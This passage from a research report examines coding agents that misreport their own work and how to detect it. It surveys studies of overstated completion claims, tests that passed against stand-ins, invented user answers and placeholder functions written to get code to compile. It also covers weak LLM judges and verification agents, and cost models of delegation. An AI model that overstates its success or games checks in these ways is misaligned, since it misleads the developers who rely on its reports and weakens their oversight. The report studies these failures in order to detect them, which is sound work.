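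| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "All changes are in place", although some fields on the page still lacked the new menu |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | "All clean" for a code check whose saved output showed only that it had run |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | A possible cause of missing sound, stated as the established cause |
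| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A healthy result from an old version, credited to a new one |

The counts add up to more than 339 because some claims belong to two categories. Two researchers sorted the claims independently and agreed well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In the largest category, agents claimed 110 times that work was complete when a required part was missing. In another 71 claims, they promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle. In one of these cases, an agent raised a program's default search limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every finding. The search page still requested 100 results each time, so the new default had no effect.

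In the remaining overstated claims, agents treated an intermediate result as proof of the final one. One agent rebuilt a plugin and ran a start-up test, which passed in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program. The agent then assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but the plugin hung on the next attempt. Yang and colleagues suggest that a faithful report would have included the test result, the use of a stand-in and the fact that nobody had yet tried the real program.

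The 69.3% is a share of only the claims that users noticed and agents withdrew. Users are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong technical explanation, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all unfaithful claims.

### Real evidence and wrong conclusions

Most of these agents had done the work they reported. In one session, an agent created four to-do files, saved them to the project, and reported that the number of pending items had risen from 6 to 14. The directory listing showed ten files: the original six and the four additions. Only the agent's total was wrong, and it could have got the correct one by counting the files with code.

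In another case, an agent had to update a pull request, which asks a project's maintainers to accept the changes on a particular branch, or version, of the code. The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." However, it had uploaded the code to a new branch in the main project, while the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's fork, their own copy of the project. The tests were evidence that the merged code worked, and the successful upload showed that it had reached a branch, but the agent wrongly concluded that it had reached the pull request.

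In the third session, an agent uploaded a fix for a live service and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". A health check had passed, but its result listed an older version of the code. Later checks showed that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

In both cases, a supervisor who asked only whether the tests or the health check had passed would have received a true answer. Checking whether the result belonged to the right version of the code in the right place would have been more useful. Each saved version has its own identifier, so a program could compare the new version's identifier with the one in the pull request or the running service.

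### What the follow-up involved

Yang and colleagues traced 286 cases from the faulty report to the last work on the problem.

| Follow-up per case | Average | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35.2 | 19 | 85.8 |
| Recorded time in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The median time is less than half the average, so a few long cases account for much of the total. Recorded time covers the agent's replies and tool use but not the pauses before the user's next message. It therefore leaves out much of the time developers spent finding the problem.

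The figures also include work that the agent should already have done. In the pull-request case, the user saw that the request still showed conflicts and questioned the report. The agent first tried another branch name, which changed nothing, then found the fork, uploaded the merged code there and confirmed that the request had updated. If the report had been accurate, the user would not have had to discover the problem, but the agent would still have had to upload the code to the fork. The to-do case needed less repair, although the wrong total was also in a status file and the correction required a separate pull request.

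In these cases, users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. A language model assigned the labels and the researchers reviewed them. Some users may have been reacting to the broken software more than to the inaccurate report.

### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

Cases that start from a complaint can't show how common the problem is, so Yang and colleagues drew 500 other sessions at random and were able to take one work report from each of 435. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%). Of the reports with unfaithful claims, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

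This share covers errors of very different importance, from a harmless miscount to a fix missing from the live service. It also leaves out claims that the researchers couldn't settle from the records, so it may be too low. They describe it as a result for their sample, not an estimate for all of SWE-chat, whose developers are early adopters working on public projects.

A stricter definition gives a much lower figure for the same collection. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used Claude Opus 5 to look for overselling, meaning reports that would lead a reasonable user to believe the work was better or more fully checked than the evidence showed. It found severe cases in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant, such as an agent inventing test results, or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code going live. The two percentages are compatible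 because most of the claims Yang and colleagues counted would not meet this standard.

Other studies measure how many completion claims are false. In a test of *Coati* (2026), an agent that operates phone apps, 9 of 112 completion claims (8%) were false when no audit checked them. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared the agents' final reports with their own records. The records contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In one of the contradicted reports, GPT-5.6 Sol said its final program produced the required files for both practice cases, but it had never run the version it delivered.

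In this study, a builder's report could be faithful even if the agent it built failed hidden test cases, because the builder had never seen those cases. Eleven of the newly built agents ended development with scores of at least 90 out of 100, then averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A builder could therefore report its development scores accurately and still deliver a poor agent. Some delivered agents also misreported their own work. Wang and colleagues examined 33 modified agents on six hidden cases each, and 13 reported at least one outcome that their own logs or files contradicted.

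### Shares among known failures

Several higher percentages are calculated only from failed work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but an automated check shows that it hasn't. Some of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service jobs in which an agent might tell a customer that a refund has gone through when the database contains no refund.

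Advani counted 616 false successes, which made up 35.6% of the 1,730 failed runs but only 6.2% of all 9,876 runs, because most runs succeeded. In the airline and retail jobs, false successes made up 45% to 48% of failures but only about 10% of runs. In the telecom jobs, they made up 3% of failures. The simulated telecom customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims. Advani doesn't treat this as established, because the jobs also differed in other ways.

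Advani's other source, AppWorld, has agents carry out tasks in simulated personal apps and record whether they succeeded. In 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded outcome, the agent recorded success. These runs used older models such as GPT-4o. Advani left out two agent designs whose answers were uninformative because they always recorded success, so the 75.8% covers only agents that sometimes recorded failure.

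*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 recent models on file reviews. The files fit within each model's context window, and a file counted as read if the agent saw a single line unique to it. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 reviews. They falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of these and failed to mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read every file.

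The models misled users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 explicitly claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews and admitted the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews, but did not mention the gap in 54. Counting only false statements would make Grok look far more reliable than it was.

| Source | Population | Share | What the share counts |
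|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 reports from random sessions | 37.2% | At least one unfaithful claim |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% | Severe overselling |
| *Coati* | 112 completion claims | 8.0% | False claims |
| Wang and colleagues | 40 reports claiming completion | 22.5% | Reports that the records contradict |
| Advani | 9,876 tau2-bench runs | 6.2% | False success |
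| Advani | 1,730 failed tau2-bench runs | 35.6% | False success |
| Smyth and colleagues | 1,140 file reviews | 54.6% | Misleading reports on incomplete reviews |
| Smyth and colleagues | 774 incomplete file reviews | 80.4% | Misleading reports |

Someone who has just received a report doesn't yet know whether the work failed, so the relevant rates of false reporting are those measured across all reports, claims or runs. None of them is a general error rate, because they are based on different tasks and different definitions of a false report.

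### Whether misreporting is growing

Yang and colleagues call unfaithful reporting a growing concern and cite a study by Tang and colleagues, who examined 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories. With the help of GPT-5.4, they found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of these episodes. This is a share of complaints, so it excludes false reports that developers believed or corrected without objecting.

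Between February 2025 and April 2026, the share of complaints that involved misreporting rose, but total complaints per user message fell. Misreporting may therefore have become rarer, but more slowly than other problems.

A change in how people used agents may also explain part of the rise. Misreporting made up a higher share of complaints in command-line sessions than in code-editor sessions (26.7% against 20.4%), and command-line sessions became more common during the period. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two types separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant. The study shows that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints, but not that agents misreported their work more often.

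### Error or deception

A false report is deceptive, in the sense used earlier, only if the agent gives it because it will mislead. Most of these studies don't try to establish that. In the cases from Yang and colleagues, the agent's later admission shows that a claim was wrong or unsupported, but not why the agent made it. Smyth and colleagues chose a definition that doesn't require judging intent, and their prompts gave the agents no reason to conceal anything. Tang and colleagues couldn't determine the cause of 48% of the misreporting episodes.

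The rubric in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* addresses the question more directly. It distinguishes an agent that misread real evidence, such as a test summary, from one that invented a result. It also looks for cases where the agent states in its reasoning text that a claim is false but asserts it to the user. That would be much stronger evidence of deception, but the 1.8% figure isn't a rate of deception because it also includes invented results and cases with serious consequences.

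It can be hard to tell whether an agent that fabricates something meant to mislead. In one of the rubric's examples, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software plan, but the tool for asking questions was broken, and all 16 questions came back with empty answers. After each one, the agent's reasoning named a choice that the user had supposedly made. The agent then saved about a dozen of these invented choices in a file for later agents to follow. The rubric rates this as severe because the agent had no basis for any of them. But the agent's reasoning contained the same inventions as its report, so the transcript doesn't show that it meant to mislead.

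Advani found something similar in Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which falsely reported success in 79% of its failed tau2-bench tasks, the highest share of any model tested. In its reasoning, the model tended to explain why an action should have worked and then assert, without checking, that it had.

Training could produce overstated reports without intent to deceive. Tang and colleagues suggest that developers reward agents for working code and for saying the work is done, because honest reporting is harder to measure. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical agents with and without rewards for accurate reports.

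### Checking a report against the record

A developer could ask another model to judge whether the work succeeded. Advani tested how well five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, could separate false successes from real ones in tau2-bench, using several different instructions. Sonnet 4.5 got the best result, an AUROC of 0.64 (0.5 is chance), when the agent's closing message was removed. Giving Sonnet the full task specification didn't improve on that score.

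The judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of success. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs that ended with the agent claiming success 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs that ended with it admitting failure, whatever the real outcome. In AppWorld, where the judges saw only the agent's actions and no closing message, the best AUROC was 0.54, and they tended to mistake long, complicated sequences of actions for completed work.

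Simple statistical classifiers that Advani trained on labelled runs did better, with AUROCs of about 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. If a reviewer could inspect only 10% of the tau2-bench runs, using the classifier to choose them would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the runs it flagged would be false alarms. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of a particular job. When Advani trained classifiers on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.70.

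Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, on the newer GPT-6 Astra. The checker receives the complete work report and the conversation and tool records up to that point, but nothing that happened afterwards, such as a user's complaint. It picks out each checkable claim, looks for problems in the four categories, and returns a verdict with the evidence. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked, "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

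They tested both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly sampled reports. The counts below are calculated from the published rates. Recall is the share of unfaithful claims that a method flagged, and precision is the share of flagged claims that were unfaithful.

| Method | Found, of 484 unfaithful claims | False alarms, of 1,872 faithful claims | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
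| FaithDetector | 421 | 42 | 86.98% | 90.93% |
| Plain request | 289 | 78 | 59.71% | 78.75% |

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more items as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector caught the difference, while the plain request found no clear problem. FaithDetector was too strict in another case, where an agent reported that an installation command had created a file. The command normally does this, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had checked for the file afterwards.

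Treating an alarm as a binary confidence signal gives FaithDetector an AUROC of about 0.92 and the plain request about 0.78. Both are well above the 0.64 of Advani's best judge, but the comparison is loose because Advani's judges were older models and had to assess a whole task, whereas GPT-6 Astra could compare individual statements with the record.

The test also doesn't show which part of FaithDetector's design produced the improvement, since its instructions differed from the plain request in several ways. The researchers warn that their annotations may share some of FaithDetector's errors. FaithDetector can judge claims only against the records it receives. If an agent accurately reports that a plugin passed a test with a stand-in for the real program, the claim is faithful even if the plugin hangs in the program itself.

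## When it pays to delegate without checking

Checking an agent's work takes time, so it can be sensible to accept some results without a check. The choice depends on how often the agent fails, how much harm an unnoticed error would do and how much effort a check takes. Unchecked delegation means accepting a result without inspecting or testing it. A developer who has an agent write a program and then runs tests on it has delegated the writing but is still checking the result.

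### The cost of an accepted error

Suppose that an engineer could do a job by hand at a cost of $w$. Giving it to an agent costs $d$, which covers writing the instructions and paying for the model. The agent succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails and the engineer accepts the result anyway, the error costs $L$, including any damage and the work of finding and fixing it. The expected cost of unchecked delegation is then

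$$C_{\text{unchecked}}=d+(1-p)L.$$

Unchecked delegation is cheaper than doing the job by hand if this is below $w$, or equivalently if

$$p>1-\frac{w-d}{L}.$$

In this example, $w=200$ and $d=5$, both in minutes of the engineer's time. If an accepted error takes up 300 minutes, delegating without checking saves time on average as long as the agent succeeds more than 35% of the time. If an error takes up 5,000 minutes, about two weeks of work, the agent has to succeed more than 96.1% of the time.

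Now add a check that costs $c$ and catches a share $r$ of the faults, which the engineer then redoes by hand. The expected cost becomes

$$C_{\text{checked}}=d+c+(1-p)\bigl[rw+(1-r)L\bigr].$$

With $p=0.9$, $c=40$, $r=0.9$ and $L=5{,}000$, this is $5+40+0.1\times(180+500)=113$, compared with $5+500=505$ for unchecked delegation. With $L=300$, the check costs more than it saves.

| Cost of an accepted error | By hand | Unchecked | Checked | Cheapest |
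|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 35 | 66 | Unchecked |
| 1,000 | 200 | 105 | 73 | Checked |
| 5,000 | 200 | 505 | 113 | Checked |
| 20,000 | 200 | 2,005 | 263 | By hand |

A check is worth its cost when $c<(1-p)\,r\,(L-w)$, which in this example means $L$ above about 644. Above 13,700, the faults that the check misses cost so much that working by hand is cheapest. Between those values, checked delegation is cheapest, although unchecked delegation still costs less than working by hand until $L$ reaches 1,950. At 5,000, checked delegation costs just over half as much as working by hand, and unchecked delegation costs two and a half times as much.

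The model leaves out the engineer's own mistakes. If 2% of hand-made results were wrong and each error cost 5,000, working by hand would cost 300 instead of 200. The model also leaves out correct work that the check rejects, although the checker in the CAD tests by Rodrigues and colleagues rejected 11 correct parts. If the engineer redid a tenth of the correct results because the check had rejected them, the cost with checking would rise by 18.

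A more serious simplification is the single figure for $L$, because losses from errors can be very unequal. Suppose 99 errors in 100 cause a loss of 100 minutes each and the other causes a loss of 490,100. The average is 5,000, but an engineer who had seen only a dozen errors would probably estimate it at 100 and stop checking. The model also assumes that jobs are independent. An agent that misreads the same specification in 50 jobs produces 50 related errors, which makes the total loss far less predictable. Finally, users rarely know $p$ for their own work, and it varies from job to job.

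### Why a warning changes the calculation

An error costs $L$ only if the engineer accepts it. If the agent's program crashes, or the agent reports that it failed, the engineer can do the job by hand for $w$. With the same agent and the same 10% failure rate, delegation costs $5+0.1\times200=25$ if every failure is visible and 505 if none is. The error rate doesn't change, so this twentyfold difference comes entirely from whether the engineer can see the failures.

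Confidence could provide such a warning. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a particular result is wrong. Checking that result is worthwhile if

$$\pi>\frac{c}{r(L-w)}.$$

The threshold for the chance of error is 44% at an error cost of 300, 5.6% at 1,000 and 0.9% at 5,000. At a cost of 5,000, the engineer should skip the check only for results that are more than 99.1% likely to be right. A stated confidence of 0.99 wouldn't quite be enough even if it were accurate, and DeepSeek-V3.2's average of 0.99 in the CAD tests was far from accurate.

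If the engineer checks only the 20% of results in which the agent is least confident, the saving depends on how many of the failures are in that 20%.

| Policy | Cost if an error costs 1,000 | Cost if an error costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 105 | 505 |
| Check a fifth containing 20% of failures | 99 | 427 |
| Check a fifth containing 90% of failures | 48 | 124 |
| Check a fifth containing every failure | 41 | 81 |
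| Check everything | 73 | 113 |

If a model's confidence carries no information, the least confident fifth of its results contains 20% of the failures, as a random fifth would. Every result then has the same 10% chance of being wrong, so if checking one is worthwhile, checking all of them is. When the least confident fifth contains 90% of the failures, checking only that fifth is better than checking everything if an error costs 1,000, but slightly worse if an error costs 5,000. Treated as a yes-or-no flag, that signal has an AUROC of about 0.89, whereas the bare completion claims in the single-reply CAD tests had an AUROC of 0.50.

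### How errors compound over a long job

A long job gives an agent more chances to fail. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $q$, the steps are independent and any error ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability $q^n$. At 99% per step, a 10-step job succeeds 90% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. For the 100-step job to succeed 90% of the time, each step would need to succeed with a probability of about 99.9%.

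This calculation overstates failure if the agent notices and repairs some of its errors. Let $k$ be the share that it repairs. The probability of success is then

$$\bigl[1-(1-q)(1-k)\bigr]^n.$$

If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, it has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task without an error. Repairing half of the errors raises the chance of success to 61%, and repairing nine tenths raises it to 90%. A failed test or a crash is easy to notice, so an agent can often repair the cause. A confident error that causes no visible problem, such as a miscounted list, passes into the next step, which makes this kind of error the most likely to compound.

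The ability to recover from mistakes seems to matter in practice. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, reports that models can complete longer tasks mainly because they have become more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, and because they reason and use tools better.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR's time horizons give an estimate of $p$ for software jobs of different lengths. METR measures or estimates how long a skilled person needs for each task, has agents attempt it several times and fits a curve to the results. The curve described by METR (2026) can be written as

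$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a headline 50% horizon of about 12 hours, meaning that it failed jobs of that length as often as it completed them. Its 80% horizon was only a little over one hour. At 50% reliability, unchecked delegation pays only if an accepted error costs less than about twice as much as doing the job by hand. At 80%, the limit is about five times. In the example above, an error costs 25 times as much as the job, so unchecked delegation pays only if the success rate is above 96.1%.

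METR doesn't publish a horizon for reliability this high. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of well under a minute, but that figure isn't reliable because the curve doesn't capture models' occasional failures on very easy tasks well.

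The same weakness affects the published horizons. When METR refitted the curve as if Opus had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, Opus's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more than 2 hours. The choice of tasks has an even larger effect, often doubling or halving the horizon. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and estimated the rest. By May 2026, METR was warning that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

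The two horizons also allow a rough test of simple compounding. If Opus made fatal errors at a constant hourly rate, an 80% chance of success on a task of about one hour would fall below 10% on a 12-hour task. The fitted curve gives 50%, which suggests that simple compounding greatly overstates failure. But with the refitted curve, a constant error rate predicts nearly 40%, so most of the gap could come from the choice of curve.

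When GPT-5 repeatedly attempted tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its errors at each step had been independent, it would have had mixed results on nearly all the tasks. An agent's average success rate may therefore describe hardly any particular job. Someone who learns which kinds of jobs an agent always completes could safely leave those unchecked, but a few successes on one kind of job are little evidence about another kind.

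METR's tasks are also easier to delegate than much real work because they are self-contained, come with clear instructions and have results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Horizon calculations also treat visible and silent failures the same, so they don't show how many would incur the loss $L$.

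### Review at a company with 802 developers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines how checking changed when a company delegated more of its programming. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to double their number of merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as created by AI.

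| Measure | Before | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also tripled, their number rose about ninefold. The number with a written comment rose by roughly two thirds, so people didn't do less detailed review overall, but it covered a smaller share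 of the total.

Most of this doesn't count as unchecked delegation, because AI tools reviewed most of the changes. An approval without comment is harder to classify. The reviewer may have read every line or none, so the effort the review took and the share of faults it catches are unknown.

He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence that the company could reduce human review without lowering quality, but the researchers warn that these measures miss undiscovered defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain. A company that runs its own online service can also limit the harm from many errors by quickly undoing a bad change, whereas a manufacturer can't undo a cut in metal.

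Human review still slowed the work. After the target was announced, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to a decision, even after the researchers controlled for pull request size. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI that show a similar problem in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but review took 91% longer and bug counts rose by 9%.

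Some companies have removed human reviewers altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the software company StrongDM's rule that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Critics argue that a person should still control what gets merged or review selected risks. A company that bans human review may still test its code, but under the cost model, removing the reviewer makes sense only if tests and other checks catch enough of the expensive errors.

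### More code than releases

If writing code were the only constraint on releasing software, releases should rise about as fast as the amount of code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers who had not.

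| Output | Increase after adopting all three generations of tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | 180% |
| Projects | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The tools ranged from autocomplete to autonomous agents. The researchers also found a moderate increase in new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to human bottlenecks and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. At such a low value, more AI effort can do little to make up for a shortage of human effort. A simple production function with this elasticity shows the effect:

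$$Y=\left(\tfrac12A^{-3}+\tfrac12H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3},$$

where $A$ is AI effort, $H$ is human effort and $Y$ is output. If all three start at 1 and $A$ rises by 180% while $H$ stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are chosen for illustration and don't come from the study.

Work other than checking may be the bottleneck. People also decide what to build, coordinate with colleagues and judge whether a product is ready. Some of the extra commits may also have been of little value. The study supports the claim that human work limits the gains from delegation, but it doesn't show that fear of confident errors holds releases back.

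### How often people step in

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier sorted the company's researchers' requests by outcome and by how long a person would have needed.

Fewer than half of the successes on these tasks therefore came without help. If some of those interventions rescued a failing task, the success rate of supervised agents overestimates $p$ for unchecked delegation. Researchers may also have stepped in to change the goal or add a preference. The success rate also excludes tasks with an uncertain outcome, which could include failures that nobody had found.

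The same data show that people can delegate a lot of work without watching every step. By mid-August 2026, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Researchers could not have followed all of that work as it happened, so they must have chosen when to check it.

### What a company's share of AI-written code shows

Companies already delegate much of their programming to language models, which is the strongest evidence that confident errors don't block delegation. Anthropic, among others, cites the share of its merged code that its own model, Claude, writes, but that share doesn't show who checked the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI created about 90% of the pull requests by the end of the study, but people reviewed 68% of all pull requests and automated reviewers reviewed 84%.

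A high share therefore refutes the claim that agents are too unreliable for large-scale delegation. It doesn't show that a company could accept the same code without reviews or tests. That depends on how many faults the checks caught and how much those faults would have cost, which a code share doesn't measure.

### The port of Bun to Rust

The checks are easier to see in a single large job with a detailed public account. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a programming language that leaves much of the memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate it into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors. About 64 copies of the model worked at a time, and after 11 days Sumner merged a change that added just over a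 million lines.

Several kinds of checks made this possible.

| Check | What it compared or tested |
|---|---|
| Rust compiler | Whether the code obeyed the language's rules |
| Two or more AI reviewers for each change | Whether the new code contained bugs or differed from the original |
| Existing test suite | Whether Bun still behaved as before |
| Sumner's own reading and monitoring | Whether the agents and reviewers were doing their jobs |

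The test suite was especially useful because it was written in TypeScript, a language related to JavaScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. On one Linux system, it contained 60,624 tests with almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner reports that no tests were skipped or deleted, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running before he merged the code.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* points out that preparation also mattered. Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and tried the method on three files before applying it to all 1,448. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the instructions that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand.

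The agents did produce work that looked better than it was. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled but couldn't do its job. An engineer who checked only whether it compiled would have accepted it. Sumner added a rule that the AI reviewers must reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped using stand-ins within hours.

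The port also shows why compounding the error rate of each step is a poor guide when checks catch errors along the way. The port took 6,502 commits. If each had a 99% chance of being right and no error could be repaired, the chance of finishing without an error would have been effectively zero. The agents made many errors, including about 16,000 that the compiler listed at one stage, but they could fix these because the compiler located each one.

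Some errors got through every check. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked before the port and broke after it, and says his team has fixed them all. In one case, the agents left a temporary value of 64 in place of a much larger number. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit. The tests passed because none of them used that many names.

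The team merged the code before fully releasing it, which limited the harm such errors could do. In July, the public could get the Rust version only as a preview. By then the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review and was testing the parsers, the parts of Bun that read code and data files, with automatically generated input. However, Anthropic had been using the new version in its coding tool Claude Code since June. Willison (2026) found a version number in his copy of Claude Code that supports this, although it doesn't show how well the port works.

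Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used, so his account isn't independent. The case is also unusually favourable to delegation. The old program defined the right behaviour in detail, and the tests already existed from years of earlier work. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with and may have to write the tests before it can check the agent's work.

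The port cost about $165,000 at the public price of the model. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to do it by hand, which would almost certainly have cost more. But he says the team would never have spent that year on it, because it would have had to stop fixing bugs and adding features. For a job that nobody would otherwise do, the cost of delegation should be compared with the value of having the job done, not with $w$. On that basis, delegation can pay even when checking is expensive.

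## How verification agents work and where they fail

Sumner's port of Bun relied on a compiler, a test suite, and AI reviewers that read each change. Unlike a compiler, which applies fixed rules, a reviewer built on a language model gives an opinion that may itself be confidently wrong. A verification agent is a model-based system that judges whether another agent's output is correct. It is useful if it catches enough faults without rejecting too much good work.

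### Choices in building a verification agent

The builder of a verification agent chooses what the agent inspects, what question it answers, which model it uses, which tools it can run and what happens after its verdict.

A verification agent can inspect the finished work alone, or also the original request and the worker's log. The worker's own explanation can mislead the agent, and logs are often long, which makes the relevant evidence hard to find. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell if a piece of work met a single written requirement. It scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met requirements that a model recognised and the share of unmet ones that it caught. The best score was 94.7% for research reports, which averaged 7,100 tokens, and 89.4% for coding logs,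 which averaged 49,400. Coding logs also contain failed attempts and later repairs, so length may not be the only reason for the difference.

A checker may answer a different question from the one it was asked. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from their data, a user asked a coding assistant to paste a secret key into the chat. The assistant rightly refused, but its refusal revealed an internal rule that it was supposed to keep hidden. The checker was asked whether the assistant had kept its instructions hidden, and it answered yes because the key had stayed secret. Asking about several requirements at once is cheaper, but it made the checkers less accurate.

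Tools matter because they let a checker run a program and observe the result, rather than predict it from reading the code.

After the verdict, the surrounding software may accept the work, send it back or refer it to a person. Sending it back gives a faulty result more chances to get through. Suppose a checker catches 80% of faulty results, and an agent gets three attempts at a job that it can't do. If the checker's errors are independent, the chance that it accepts one of the three is $1-0.8^3$, or 49%.

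In practice, a checker tends to repeat its errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined sets of eight answers that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to the same prompt, and found a correlation of 0.53 between the checker's errors within a set. With a correlation of $\rho$, eight answers carry as much information about the checker's errors as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\rho}=\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

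independent ones. The correlation was highest for answers with a complicated structure, such as fractions and roots. A checker that repeats its errors is less likely to accept a bad third attempt by chance, but if it missed a fault once, it will probably miss it again.

### Reviewers built on the worker's own model

The simplest reviewer is a second copy of the model that did the work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested such reviewers on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, graded by running tests. The average task required changing 107 lines across about four files.

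GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it or after seeing the finished patch. In another version, the second agent had to search the patch for bugs before giving its estimate. The estimating agents could read the project's files but not run code, so they couldn't see the test results.

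| Result | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Predicted success before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Predicted success after an ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Predicted success after a search for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC of an ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
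| ECE of an ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

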